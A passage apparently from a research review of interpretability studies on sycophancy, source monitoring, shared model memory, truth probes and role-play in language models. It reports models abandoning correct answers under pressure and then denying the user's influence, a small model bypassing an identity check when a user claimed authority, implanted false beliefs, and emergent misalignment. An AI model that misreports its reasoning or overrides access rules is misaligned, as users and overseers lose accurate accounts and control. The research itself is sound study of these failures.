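and set 1,000 of the highest-scoring weights to zero, after protecting those that mattered most for ordinary answers. Sycophancy fell, and general abilities hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. Repeating the selection with fresh examples of sycophancy gave 70% to 85% overlap, so the two behaviours share some machinery but not all of it.

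### Does the network still register the error?

Pandey (2026) argued in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that models notice a user's mistake but agree regardless. Pandey ranked the attention heads of 12 openly available models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%.

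The signal evidently helps Gemma resist a mistaken user. It is less clear that the signal is present when Gemma gives in. Pandey's rankings average over many prompts, and Gemma originally resisted on most of them, so those prompts could account for much of the average.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) think the attention heads Pandey identified probably track truth rather than the user's opinion. To find where the opinion enters, they gave Llama-3.1-8B three versions of each question: a plain one, one in which the user endorsed a wrong option, and one with no user opinion but two option letters swapped. The second and third versions both change which letter the model gives, but only the second does so because of the user. They then copied activations at the final token from the plain version into the other two, one layer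 at a time.

When the letters were swapped, copying began to restore the original answer at layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. When the user gave an opinion, this began at about layer 12, so a small set of heads had brought in the opinion before retrieval started. The later heads that normally fetch the right answer then fetched the user's instead. Disabling the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on plain questions nearly unchanged. Most of the same heads were involved when the user described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

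This looks more like adopting the user's answer than retrieving the right one and hiding it. But "Are you sure?", which suggests no particular answer, worked differently. Only 4 of the 10 most important early heads were the same, and several of the others carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. So the model can still represent the right answer internally while abandoning it in its reply.

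Both findings could be true of the same conversation, because one part of the network might retrieve the user's answer while another still marks it as false. Neither Pandey nor Chen and colleagues asked later questions that depended on the disputed claim. A model that had adopted the claim should use it to answer such questions, while a model that was only repeating it might not.

### Correction or manipulation?

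A model that never gives in to the user can't be corrected. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether seven models give in more readily to users who are right. They chose questions that each model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer when the model was right, and for the right answer when the model was wrong.

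The user might simply disagree, claim expertise, cite a textbook, or repeat the demand up to five times. The wording was the same whether the user was right or wrong, except that the textbooks were real in the first case and invented in the second. In some cases of plain disagreement the user also claimed to be a student, a manager or a government regulator, but the study doesn't report results for these cases separately.

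From signal detection theory the researchers took two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is how often the model gives in when the user is right, F is how often it gives in when the user is wrong, and z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives in equally often in both cases has a d′ of zero, however high or low that rate is. The bias, c, is lower for models that give in more often overall. Each pair of percentages in the table lists F first, then H.

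| Model | Plain disagreement | Claimed expertise | Cited textbook | Repetition | d′, plain | d′, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3 / 40 | 5 / 56 | 14 / 70 | 21 / 83 | 1.63 | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 / 46 | 7 / 61 | 14 / 67 | 25 / 83 | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 / 79 | 82 / 92 | 97 / 93 | 93 / 96 | 0.68 | −0.45 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53 / 83 | 75 / 90 | 78 / 86 | 69 / 92 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
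| Ministral 3 8B | 56 / 84 | 66 / 88 | 81 / 91 | 69 / 91 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74 / 90 | 62 / 88 | 74 / 86 | 79 / 89 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 / 99 | 97 / 99 | 96 / 98 | 100 / 99 | – | – |

Llama gave in so often that its d′ means little. It abandoned only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check, so its concessions came mainly from the pressure. Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in than plain disagreement did. They also made four worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though a model that recognised the real textbooks would have had an extra clue. Stronger wording added little, and it reduced concessions by the two GPT-6 models.

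A high d′ doesn't prove that a model recognises a valid correction, because the right and wrong users argued about different questions, and a model may give up its wrong answers more easily than its right ones. Still, d′ captures something that a simple count of concessions misses. When the researchers told Llama to change its answers only for reasons that survived a re-check, it gave in to 11% of wrong users who claimed expertise, down from 97%. But it also accepted only 38% of correct challenges from users who made the same claim, down from 99%. Shapira and colleagues found much the same trade-off.

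After each conversation, Basta and colleagues asked the model whether the user had changed its answer. When models had given up a correct answer without being offered any evidence, five of them denied the user's influence in at most 9% of cases, Ministral 14B in 16%, and Ministral 8B in 31%. These figures are rough because human coders often disagreed about how to classify the explanations. Still, they bear more directly on honesty than the concessions do, because a model that gives in and then denies the user's influence misdescribes what happened.

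How readily a model gave in to users when answering questions did not predict whether it gave in when taking actions. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents who could change an email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Llama, the two GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and Ministral 14B never broke this rule. Ministral 3B did, mostly when the user claimed authority. Here the models had an explicit rule and a trusted message to check for, neither of which they had when answering questions.

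### What the user takes for granted

In all these experiments, the user states the disputed claim openly, but people often ask questions that take a false belief for granted. "Which vitamins should I take now that antibiotics have cured my flu?" presupposes that antibiotics cure flu, which they don't. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) describes presuppositions as information that speakers treat as common ground, meaning beliefs they assume their listeners share. Listeners usually accept such information without comment, even when it is new to them, which linguists call accommodation. If someone says they have to collect their sister from the station, listeners don't usually ask whether they have a sister.

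One explanation of models' agreeableness is that they learned it from human conversation. If so, a model will often fail to challenge a false claim that a user takes for granted, even if it would reject the same claim when asked about it.

Studies of medical questions provide some support. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues had three cancer specialists assess models' answers to questions drawn from real patients. The answers were generally accurate, but the models often failed to recognise or address false presuppositions. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, 2026) reports that models often answer a misguided health question as asked even when they have detected the false premise, so a failure to notice it can't be the whole explanation.

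The account also helps explain the opposite error, in which models correct a user's false belief when the user has only asked whether he or she holds it. In these questions the user states the claim outright, and the models challenge it too readily. But medical questions and questions about a user's beliefs differ in many other ways. A proper test would give the same model the same false claim, once as a presupposition and once as a statement, and compare how often the model corrects it.

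Accommodation can't explain why models give in to "I believe the answer is B", because the user is putting the claim up for discussion. Shapira and colleagues' evidence that models give a user's opinion too much weight fits these cases better. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts both repeating a false claim and failing to examine the user's assumptions as sycophancy, though the two behaviors may have different causes.

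They also raise different problems for honesty. If a model lists some suitable vitamins and ignores the remark about antibiotics, its answer may contain nothing false, and every sentence may match its answer to a neutrally worded question. A test that compares the model's statements with its beliefs would find no mismatch, but the user would still hold the false belief, and the answer would seem to confirm it.

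## How a model tells its own words from other people's

An assumption in a conversation may be false, whether it came from the user or from a guess the model made several turns earlier. The model has to identify the source to judge how much to rely on the assumption. People have the same problem with memories, for instance when they can't remember whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it.

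*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposes that people solve this problem by inferring a memory's origin from its qualities, because a memory usually has no label showing where it came from. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it will probably attribute it to the radio rather than television.

Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what people perceived from what they produced themselves. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. An encyclopedia article by Johnson and Mitchell, also called *Source Monitoring*, describes a typical error in which people who hear the words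 "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it at the time. On this account, the same process produces both correct and mistaken attributions.

The chat template labels every message and the network can look back at all of them, which seems to make the task easier for a chat model. But labels help only if the network uses them, and they don't show who first supplied a fact that several messages repeat, or whether the model generated the words in an Assistant message. Reading labels, recognising text as typical of one's own writing, and remembering who supplied a particular item are therefore three different abilities.

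### Reading the label on a message

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use role labels. They put the same text in an Assistant, a User or a System message. The texts were short, neutral descriptions without words such as "I" or "you". The researchers prepared them in advance, so a message counted as the model's own only because the template assigned it to the Assistant. A deployed model is in the same position, since the conversation is its only record of what it wrote. Developers can also write the start of an Assistant message and have the model continue it, which is called prefilling.

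Li and colleagues describe the network's activations, h, at a given layer and token as

h(role) ≈ c + 1[role = Assistant] × u + ε(role)

where c depends on the content of the text and ε covers everything else. The bracketed term is 1 for an Assistant message and 0 for any other, so u is present only in the Assistant's messages. The researchers call u the self-index. If it is large, the User and System versions of a text should have similar activations, and the Assistant version should stand apart. To check this, they measured the distances D between the three versions and calculated

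R = D(User, System) / ½[D(Assistant, User) + D(Assistant, System)]

which is small when the Assistant version is the odd one out. They calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. A layer counted as carrying the self-index if the Assistant's ratio was the smallest of the three for at least 80% of the test texts.

Of 25 openly available models, 13 had a self-index beyond the first third of their layers. The researchers also asked each model whether the model, the user or the system had written the message. Seven models recognised Assistant messages as their own, and all seven were among the 13. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. The other six models with a self-index did not use it to answer the question.

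Recognition was often far from perfect. A model passed if it attributed Assistant messages to itself at least 10 percentage points more often than any other kind. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the rest, but EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed while attributing only about a quarter of its own messages to itself. Size and skill explain little of the difference between models. Scores on a graduate-level science test were unrelated to the results, and two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B had no self-index. Li and colleagues suspect that the self-index develops when models train as agents, because an agent has to keep its own records apart from everything else it reads.

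To test whether models rely on the self-index, the researchers edited it in six of the seven models that had recognised their messages. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the Assistant and User versions of a text differed most. They replaced an Assistant message's values along those directions with the values from the User version. After this edit, the models claimed at most 7% of Assistant messages as their own. The reverse edit made models claim User messages, although the effect was small in GLM-5.3-Flash. The edited models could still multiply and report the last number in the message, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

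Li and colleagues also designed a number-guessing game in which they never ask the model who wrote a message. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other guesses it. In one message, the writer announces that they are the setter. If it is an Assistant message, the model should reply "Go ahead" and wait for a guess. If it is a User message, the model should guess. Without edits, the models in the main analysis almost always chose the right role.

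In gpt-oss-20b, removing the self-index from the Assistant's announcement reduced the share of games in which the model acted as setter by 53 percentage points, and adding it to a user's announcement raised that share by 56 points. But Qwen3.8-27B without written reasoning still acted as setter every time after the removal that abolished recognition. It may have inferred its role from other information in the conversation.

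The self-index can also depend on formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's template normally adds an empty reasoning block to earlier Assistant messages. When the researchers left it out, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if the model answered without written reasoning, though it still claimed 63% of its messages when it reasoned first. Li and colleagues note that adding the self-index to a User message, which has no such block, made the model claim that message. So the network's representation of ownership works without the block, but the network may need the block to create it.

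### Recognising typical text

Even without a label, a model might recognise its own writing because it finds the text easy to predict. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when it is torn between two equally likely tokens.

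G. and Lindsey report that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. The gap depends on what the other text is. Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, but web pages differ from chat in many ways. For a closer comparison, they had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. This advantage was almost zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama showed no advantage on text written by the post-trained version.

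The researchers traced the effect through the training of OLMo-3 32B, whose developers published the model at each stage:

| Training stage | Entropy on the model's own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | About the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues | Lower in the Assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower everywhere |
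| Reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check | Lower still, especially outside the Assistant's turn |

The effect therefore appears first in the Assistant's turn and later spreads to text without that label. In the two middle stages, models can learn from text they did not write, so a model evidently doesn't have to train on its own output to develop this response to that output. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the Assistant's turns may make a model more confident there, and that this confidence then reinforces itself.

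They tested this by adding a single token to a context and measuring how the entropy changed. If S is the surprise of that token, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, then roughly

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The model becomes more certain about what comes next when the text contains fewer surprises than it expected. This was also true of the base model, with a similar value of a. But β was close to zero for web text and strongly negative at the start of a chat reply. In a chat, the model therefore becomes more certain even when each token is exactly as surprising as expected. Another model's answer contains more surprises, which raise the entropy again.

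The effect was strongest for the default Assistant, but it also appeared when models played other characters. When the researchers told all five models to be pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the Assistant, higher when it did both as another character, and highest when the writing and reading characters differed.

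Low entropy does not mean that a model can report that it wrote something. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". Llama could often report that someone else had supplied this opening. When the researchers replaced its stored activations for the question with those from a request to describe haggis, it stopped reporting this. It was apparently comparing the opening with what it had intended to say. This comparison did not use the directions that represent surprise and entropy, so it must work differently from the entropy effect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models check their earlier intentions to distinguish words they meant to produce from inserted words. This resembles how people use traces of their own thinking in reality monitoring.

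When the model sees a text out of context, it has no record of any intention to compare it with. *AwarenessBench* (2026) therefore describes this kind of self-recognition as a judgment based on regularities in the text rather than on memory. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B read one-sentence news summaries and judged whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written and almost zero for those written by people. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its own base model. It also classified famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, although they are very easy for it to predict, so it can't have been relying on predictability alone.

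Llama's answer also depended on the character it was playing. As the Assistant, it claimed as its own 89% of the summaries it had written as a librarian and 5% of those it had written as a pirate. As a pirate, it claimed 97% of the summaries it had written as a dragon, but as a dragon it claimed only 30% of the pirate's. The same network wrote all the texts, so its answers depended on whether the text suited the character rather than whether the network had produced it.

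Other tests have found much less self-recognition. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged whether they had written particular texts, and most scored below the study's 90% baseline for accuracy. Most rarely claimed any text as their own, and when they had to name which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than guessing. G. and Lindsey studied older models and simple prompts, so it is unclear how the entropy effect works in an agent's records, where its own words alternate with documents and tool output.

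### Remembering who supplied a word

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a memory experiment that psychologists use with people. In some trials the model received a pair of related words and had to copy the second. In others it received only the first word and had to make up the second. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had made it up. The researchers tested six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families.

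When the question came within the same trial, every model recognised all of its own words. The researchers then had the models complete 10 or 20 word pairs before any questions about sources. Without feedback, the models claimed as their own 38% of the words they had made up and 24% of the words they had received, so on average they could barely tell the two apart. Most scored close to zero on d′, the measure of discrimination that Basta and colleagues used for users' corrections. Llama 3.3 70B did much better, with a d′ of 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones. In 376 of 400 conversations, one version of Gemma 3 27B claimed none of the words it had made up.

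Some of the difficulty may come from the task. The models had to copy the words they received, so their replies contained both their own words and outside words. A label on the reply was therefore not enough to answer correctly, and a model also had to check whether the word had appeared in the message before the reply. But a model that ignored that message should have claimed too many words as its own, and most models claimed too few. Copying errors don't explain the results either, since accuracy for outside words was only 79% even when the model had copied them correctly. The researchers left the software's limit on conversation length at its default, which may have cut off early turns in some of the longer conversations.

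Telling the models after each answer whether they were right raised their accuracy for their own words to 57% but lowered it for external words to the same level. One Gemma model began calling its own words external and external words its own. Llama 3.3 70B became better at telling the sources apart in the shorter conversations. But it was now usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so a model's confidence about who said something is a poor guide to whether it is right.

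People are also more likely to mistake something they imagined for something they perceived than the reverse. In similar experiments they do well above chance but make many errors. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) found that working with an AI makes it harder to remember where an idea came from. They had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they asked people to recall the source of each idea. The odds of a correct answer were 95% lower when the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone than when the person had done both alone. That drop in the odds would take someone who was right 95% of the time down to 49%.

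The comparison with human memory has limits, because people's memories fade while a model's conversation normally remains available to it word for word. Written reasoning is an exception. Young points out in a post on the forum LessWrong that many systems delete a model's earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. The model can then see its conclusion but not the steps that led to it, which are the kind of evidence people use to recognise an idea as their own.

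### When two models share a memory

Models can also exchange information without sending each other messages. As a model reads, its attention heads store keys and values for each token, and some systems let a second model read this store directly. The store records each token's position but has no field for the token's owner. In this respect, it resembles human memory more than a labelled conversation does.

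Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, tested this with two copies of the same model, called Lambda and Theta in one example. Each copy read a private card about choosing a delivery service. Lambda's card told it to give priority to speed, and Theta's told it to give priority to reliability. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let Theta's attention heads read Lambda's memory as well as Theta's own, so that each head's output became

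o = (1 − β) × o(own) + β × o(partner)

where β is the share of attention that went to the partner's memory.

Theta now always knew about the surcharge, but it often gave Lambda's priority as the one on its own card. Xu ran 600 such trials with each of two models and varied where the partner's memory sat relative to the receiver's:

| How the partner's information arrived | Qwen3-4B claims the partner's priority | Llama-3.1-8B claims the partner's priority |
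|---|---|---|
| No connection | 0% | 0% |
| Memory at the same positions as the receiver's own | 49% | 49% |
| Memory placed before the receiver's own | 5% | 43% |
| Text message, unsigned | 15% | 0% |
| Text message, signed | 0% | 0% |

Each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner, so a receiver that ignored ownership would be wrong about half the time. Both models were wrong about that often when the memories overlapped, even though the partner's card included its owner's name.

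In one trial, Qwen's Theta had written that it chose Plan Oak because reliability was its priority. When Xu doubled the weight of Lambda's memory, Theta instead wrote that it had chosen Plan Sage because speed mattered most to it, and it gave Lambda's code word as its own.

Moving the partner's memory nearly eliminated Qwen's false claims, but it did not improve the model's recall of which priority belonged to whom. When Xu asked for the partner's priority, Qwen's accuracy fell from 17% before the move to 13% after it, and Llama's fell from 41% to 32%. After the move, Llama described itself as using its own priority in 94% of its answers, but in 43% it still named the partner's priority as the one it had been assigned.

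The models couldn't detect the problem either. With the partner's memory at double weight, Qwen answered 96% of the time that someone had inserted another participant's memory into its own. It gave the same answer 94% of the time when the inserted memory was a copy of its own. Xu links these results to the framework of Johnson and colleagues, in which people judge a memory's source when they recall it. When Xu disconnected Lambda's memory before asking the questions, Qwen's false claims almost disappeared, which suggests that the model also determines whose memory it is while answering.

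### When a model takes its own guess for a user's fact

Suppose a model guesses that a user is flying from Gatwick and later writes, "Since you said you're flying from Gatwick". Even if the guess was right, the claim that the user said it is false. But if the model has lost track of the source and treats the guess as something the user said, it is misreporting its evidence without lying.

The mistake can also make the model overconfident. Suppose the model is choosing between two airports and gives Gatwick a probability of 0.6. If a user who is right 90% of the time confirms Gatwick, the probability should rise to 0.93. A model that mistakes its own guess for the user's confirmation will reach the same confidence without any new evidence. Confusing sources can also lead a model to treat text in a document as an instruction from the user.

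Users have reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mistook its own words for theirs. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) describes how Claude told itself that the typos in a draft article were intentional, then published the article. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* reports that when asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" Dwyer blamed the software around the model, which might have labelled Claude's text as the user's. If so, a model that read the labels correctly would have given the same answer. Others have since reported similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, often in very long conversations, so the models may be partly at fault.

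The self-index might help researchers tell such a mistake from a lie. If the network marked the message as the user's, Claude's reply would be an honest error. If the network marked it as the Assistant's, the case would be harder to judge, because six of the models that Li and colleagues tested had this mark but did not use it when they answered questions about authorship. Similarly, the models in Basta and colleagues' tests that denied a user had changed their answer may have been hiding the user's influence, or they may have lost track of where the new answer came from.

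## What role-play changes inside a model

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, as people of his time believed. Speaking as the Assistant, the same model will explain that no such medium exists. A model reading a story can keep a character's false belief separate from the facts, but to voice the character, it has to state that belief itself. Does the network still represent the claim as false while stating it?

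If a model playing Darwin keeps the internal information it would otherwise use to answer factual questions, it is like an actor, and only its words change. If the role alters that information too, comparing the model's words with its internal state may show no mismatch.

### Finding a truth direction

Researchers usually look for the answer with a probe. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave a model simple true and false statements about things like where a city is or what a Spanish word means. They recorded the activations at the last token and trained a linear probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. The probe's weights give a truth direction, and a new statement's score, s, is high when its activations resemble those of true statements. The method depends on labels, and researchers can label only what they know to be true, which may differ from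 what the model treats as true.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It looks for a probe p that minimises, over all questions,

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model's knowledge should be consistent in this way and that few other features would be.

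Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it can give 1 and 0 to the pair when the question mentions an animal, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the probe has found knowledge, and the method finds whichever feature stands out most in the activations.

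Their experiments showed this happening in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". Probes found without labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes found by contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but remained accurate on other subjects. Two simpler methods that also used no labels still gave the right answer.

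Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the first result may have nothing to do with opinions, because a probe could just detect whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the word at the end. Their wider worry is that the beliefs a model represents for each writer can be as consistent as knowledge. This worry doesn't depend on that experiment.

A probe trained with labels did well in all of their experiments, and most later studies use labels. But such a probe may still detect something that only correlates with truth in its training texts.

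### Conversations that reverse the reading

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a truth direction through whole conversations. They used Gemma 3 27B, an openly available chat model from Google, and yes-or-no questions with known answers. They placed each question in the user's turn, wrote "Yes" or "No" in the Assistant's turn, and read the activations at that word. They could therefore compare both answers to the same question, whichever one the model would have chosen. Their measure was

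margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other one. The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher. If it turns negative, the direction now ranks the answers the wrong way round.

A very short prompt made the first probe score false answers to science questions higher than true ones. In it, the user announced that it was opposite day, and two example answers followed, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe had perhaps learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is normally also the factual one. So the researchers trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, labelling the factual answer as factual in both.

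They then replayed two conversations that other models or people had written, as though Gemma had taken part. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how accurate Gemma's own answers were before and after.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
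|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The new probe's readings changed along with the answers. The margin became negative for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The study treats denial of experience as factual, so "accuracy" is a debatable term for questions about a model's consciousness. The questions about chakras are a better guide, and the answers to those reversed completely.

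The change in Gemma was much more local than it should have been if the model had been predicting the words of a generally unreliable writer. In that case, its representation of general facts should have shifted too, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how one falsehood leads a model to predict more. Gemma's answers about its own identity did get worse after the chakras conversation, but its replies in that conversation had included claims about what it was.

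Other results also suggest that the readings follow the role. In a debate written by a large language model, two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, and the readings swung back and forth with the side Gemma was voicing. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect when they were placed in the conversation as stories the user had asked for. One about a civilisation inside the sun changed the readings almost not at all, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers. This moved the readings much of the way back, but not all the way.

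It made little difference whether Gemma had produced the conversation itself. The reversal also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, but hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter version. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as signs of role-play rather than of a deeper change in what the model knows. They tested only a few conversations, and because they read the activations after the answer was in place, they couldn't check whether this representation had caused the answer.

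In a separate experiment, the researchers found a direction in Gemma's activations at the token before the answer and pushed the activations along it. With no prior conversation, this made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar in both settings. A direction that works as expected in one setting may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

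### Tests of how deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B and designed tests of how deeply the model believed them. The idea was roughly that a believer, unlike an actor, will keep making the same claims outside the play. The researchers proposed that a deep belief should show up in other tasks, survive challenges and have the same internal representation as ordinary knowledge.

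To test the first property for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that had absorbed the claim would use the wrong temperature in its code and allow for more wear on the ovens. To test the second, they told the model that someone had trained it on a falsehood, asked it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They used truth probes to test the third.

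Training on documents usually produced beliefs that passed the tests, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Directly editing the weights that store a fact did poorly on nearly every test.

The results for prompting are the most relevant to role-play. The researchers had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false claim and kept the best. The prompted model used the claim in related tasks, and an ordinary truth probe classified the claim as true and the original fact as false. But the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. So a probe's reading can reverse even when the model doesn't hold the new claim firmly.

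Stricter probes could tell most of the implanted claims from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model by each method, trained probes to separate true from false on all subjects but one, and tested them on that one. When the model had been trained on documents, the probes missed only the most plausible falsehoods, including every one about events after its original training ended. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the others, because the probes may have detected traces of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

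### Speaking as Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined probes with two of these behavioural tests to study characters from history. They chose ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five character types, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each, they wrote 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 false claims on matching topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the aether exists but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because all the claims are false, their truth can't explain a difference in results between the two sets.

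The researchers made Llama 3.3 70B take on each character in four ways:

- A system prompt described the person's identity, era and style.
- Up to 32 example questions and answers gave facts about the person's life without naming them.
- Fine-tuning taught the model 300 answers in character.
- Character training started from a short written description of the person's voice and worldview. The model learned to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained on self-descriptions written in character.

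The researchers' fifth method was emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case bad medical advice. The misaligned models don't play a historical figure, so the researchers tested them on other false claims, such as denials of well-documented atrocities.

To compare models, they rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1:

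z = (s − mean score of false statements) / (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements)

The shift is the change in z from the original model to the altered one. For the behavioural tests, researchers inserted a claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another conversation, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it.

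| How the researchers changed Llama | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 to 0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures in the first column can be ranked, but the ratios between them are not exact. The character training figures come from two layers and are calculated by subtracting the movement of the matched claims. The emergent misalignment shift covers only claims about historical atrocities and the people behind them, while the behavioural figures for emergent misalignment cover all 13 kinds of claim in the test.

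With prompts and examples, the probe scored the old errors, which the character would have believed, close to the matched falsehoods. Both methods lowered nearly all scores, but they lowered those of the old errors by less. The same was true of fine-tuning, and the pattern held for all 15 characters. So the role does have an effect inside the network, though a small one. With examples alone, part of this effect came from giving the model any biographical facts. Facts about other characters produced about three quarters of the effect in Llama, but none in the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

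A failure to take on the role can't explain the small change after prompting or fine-tuning. The prompted model identified itself as the character every time, and the fine-tuned model did so 98% of the time. The model given 32 examples did so only about 50% of the time, which makes it a weaker test.

When the researchers challenged the fine-tuned Darwin about the aether, he withdrew the claim and admitted that he was no physicist. They count this as evidence that the model can stay in character while giving up the belief. But he might also have backed down because their instructions describe him as modest and inclined to hedge. Fine-tuned characters defended their era's accepted truths 65% of the time, old errors 14% of the time, and matched falsehoods 0.5% of the time. A general habit of backing down, however, would not produce such a large gap between truths and errors.

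The probe also partly predicted which claims a fine-tuned character would defend. The defense rate rose from about 7% for claims scoring one standard deviation below average to 27% for those one standard deviation above. The correlation is weak (0.21), but it suggests the two methods partly measure the same thing.

Character training went further than the simpler methods. It made Llama 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths that the person could not have known. It also lowered the probe's scores for truths that the person's era had rejected, which the simpler methods did not do. Qwen changed in the same direction, but less.

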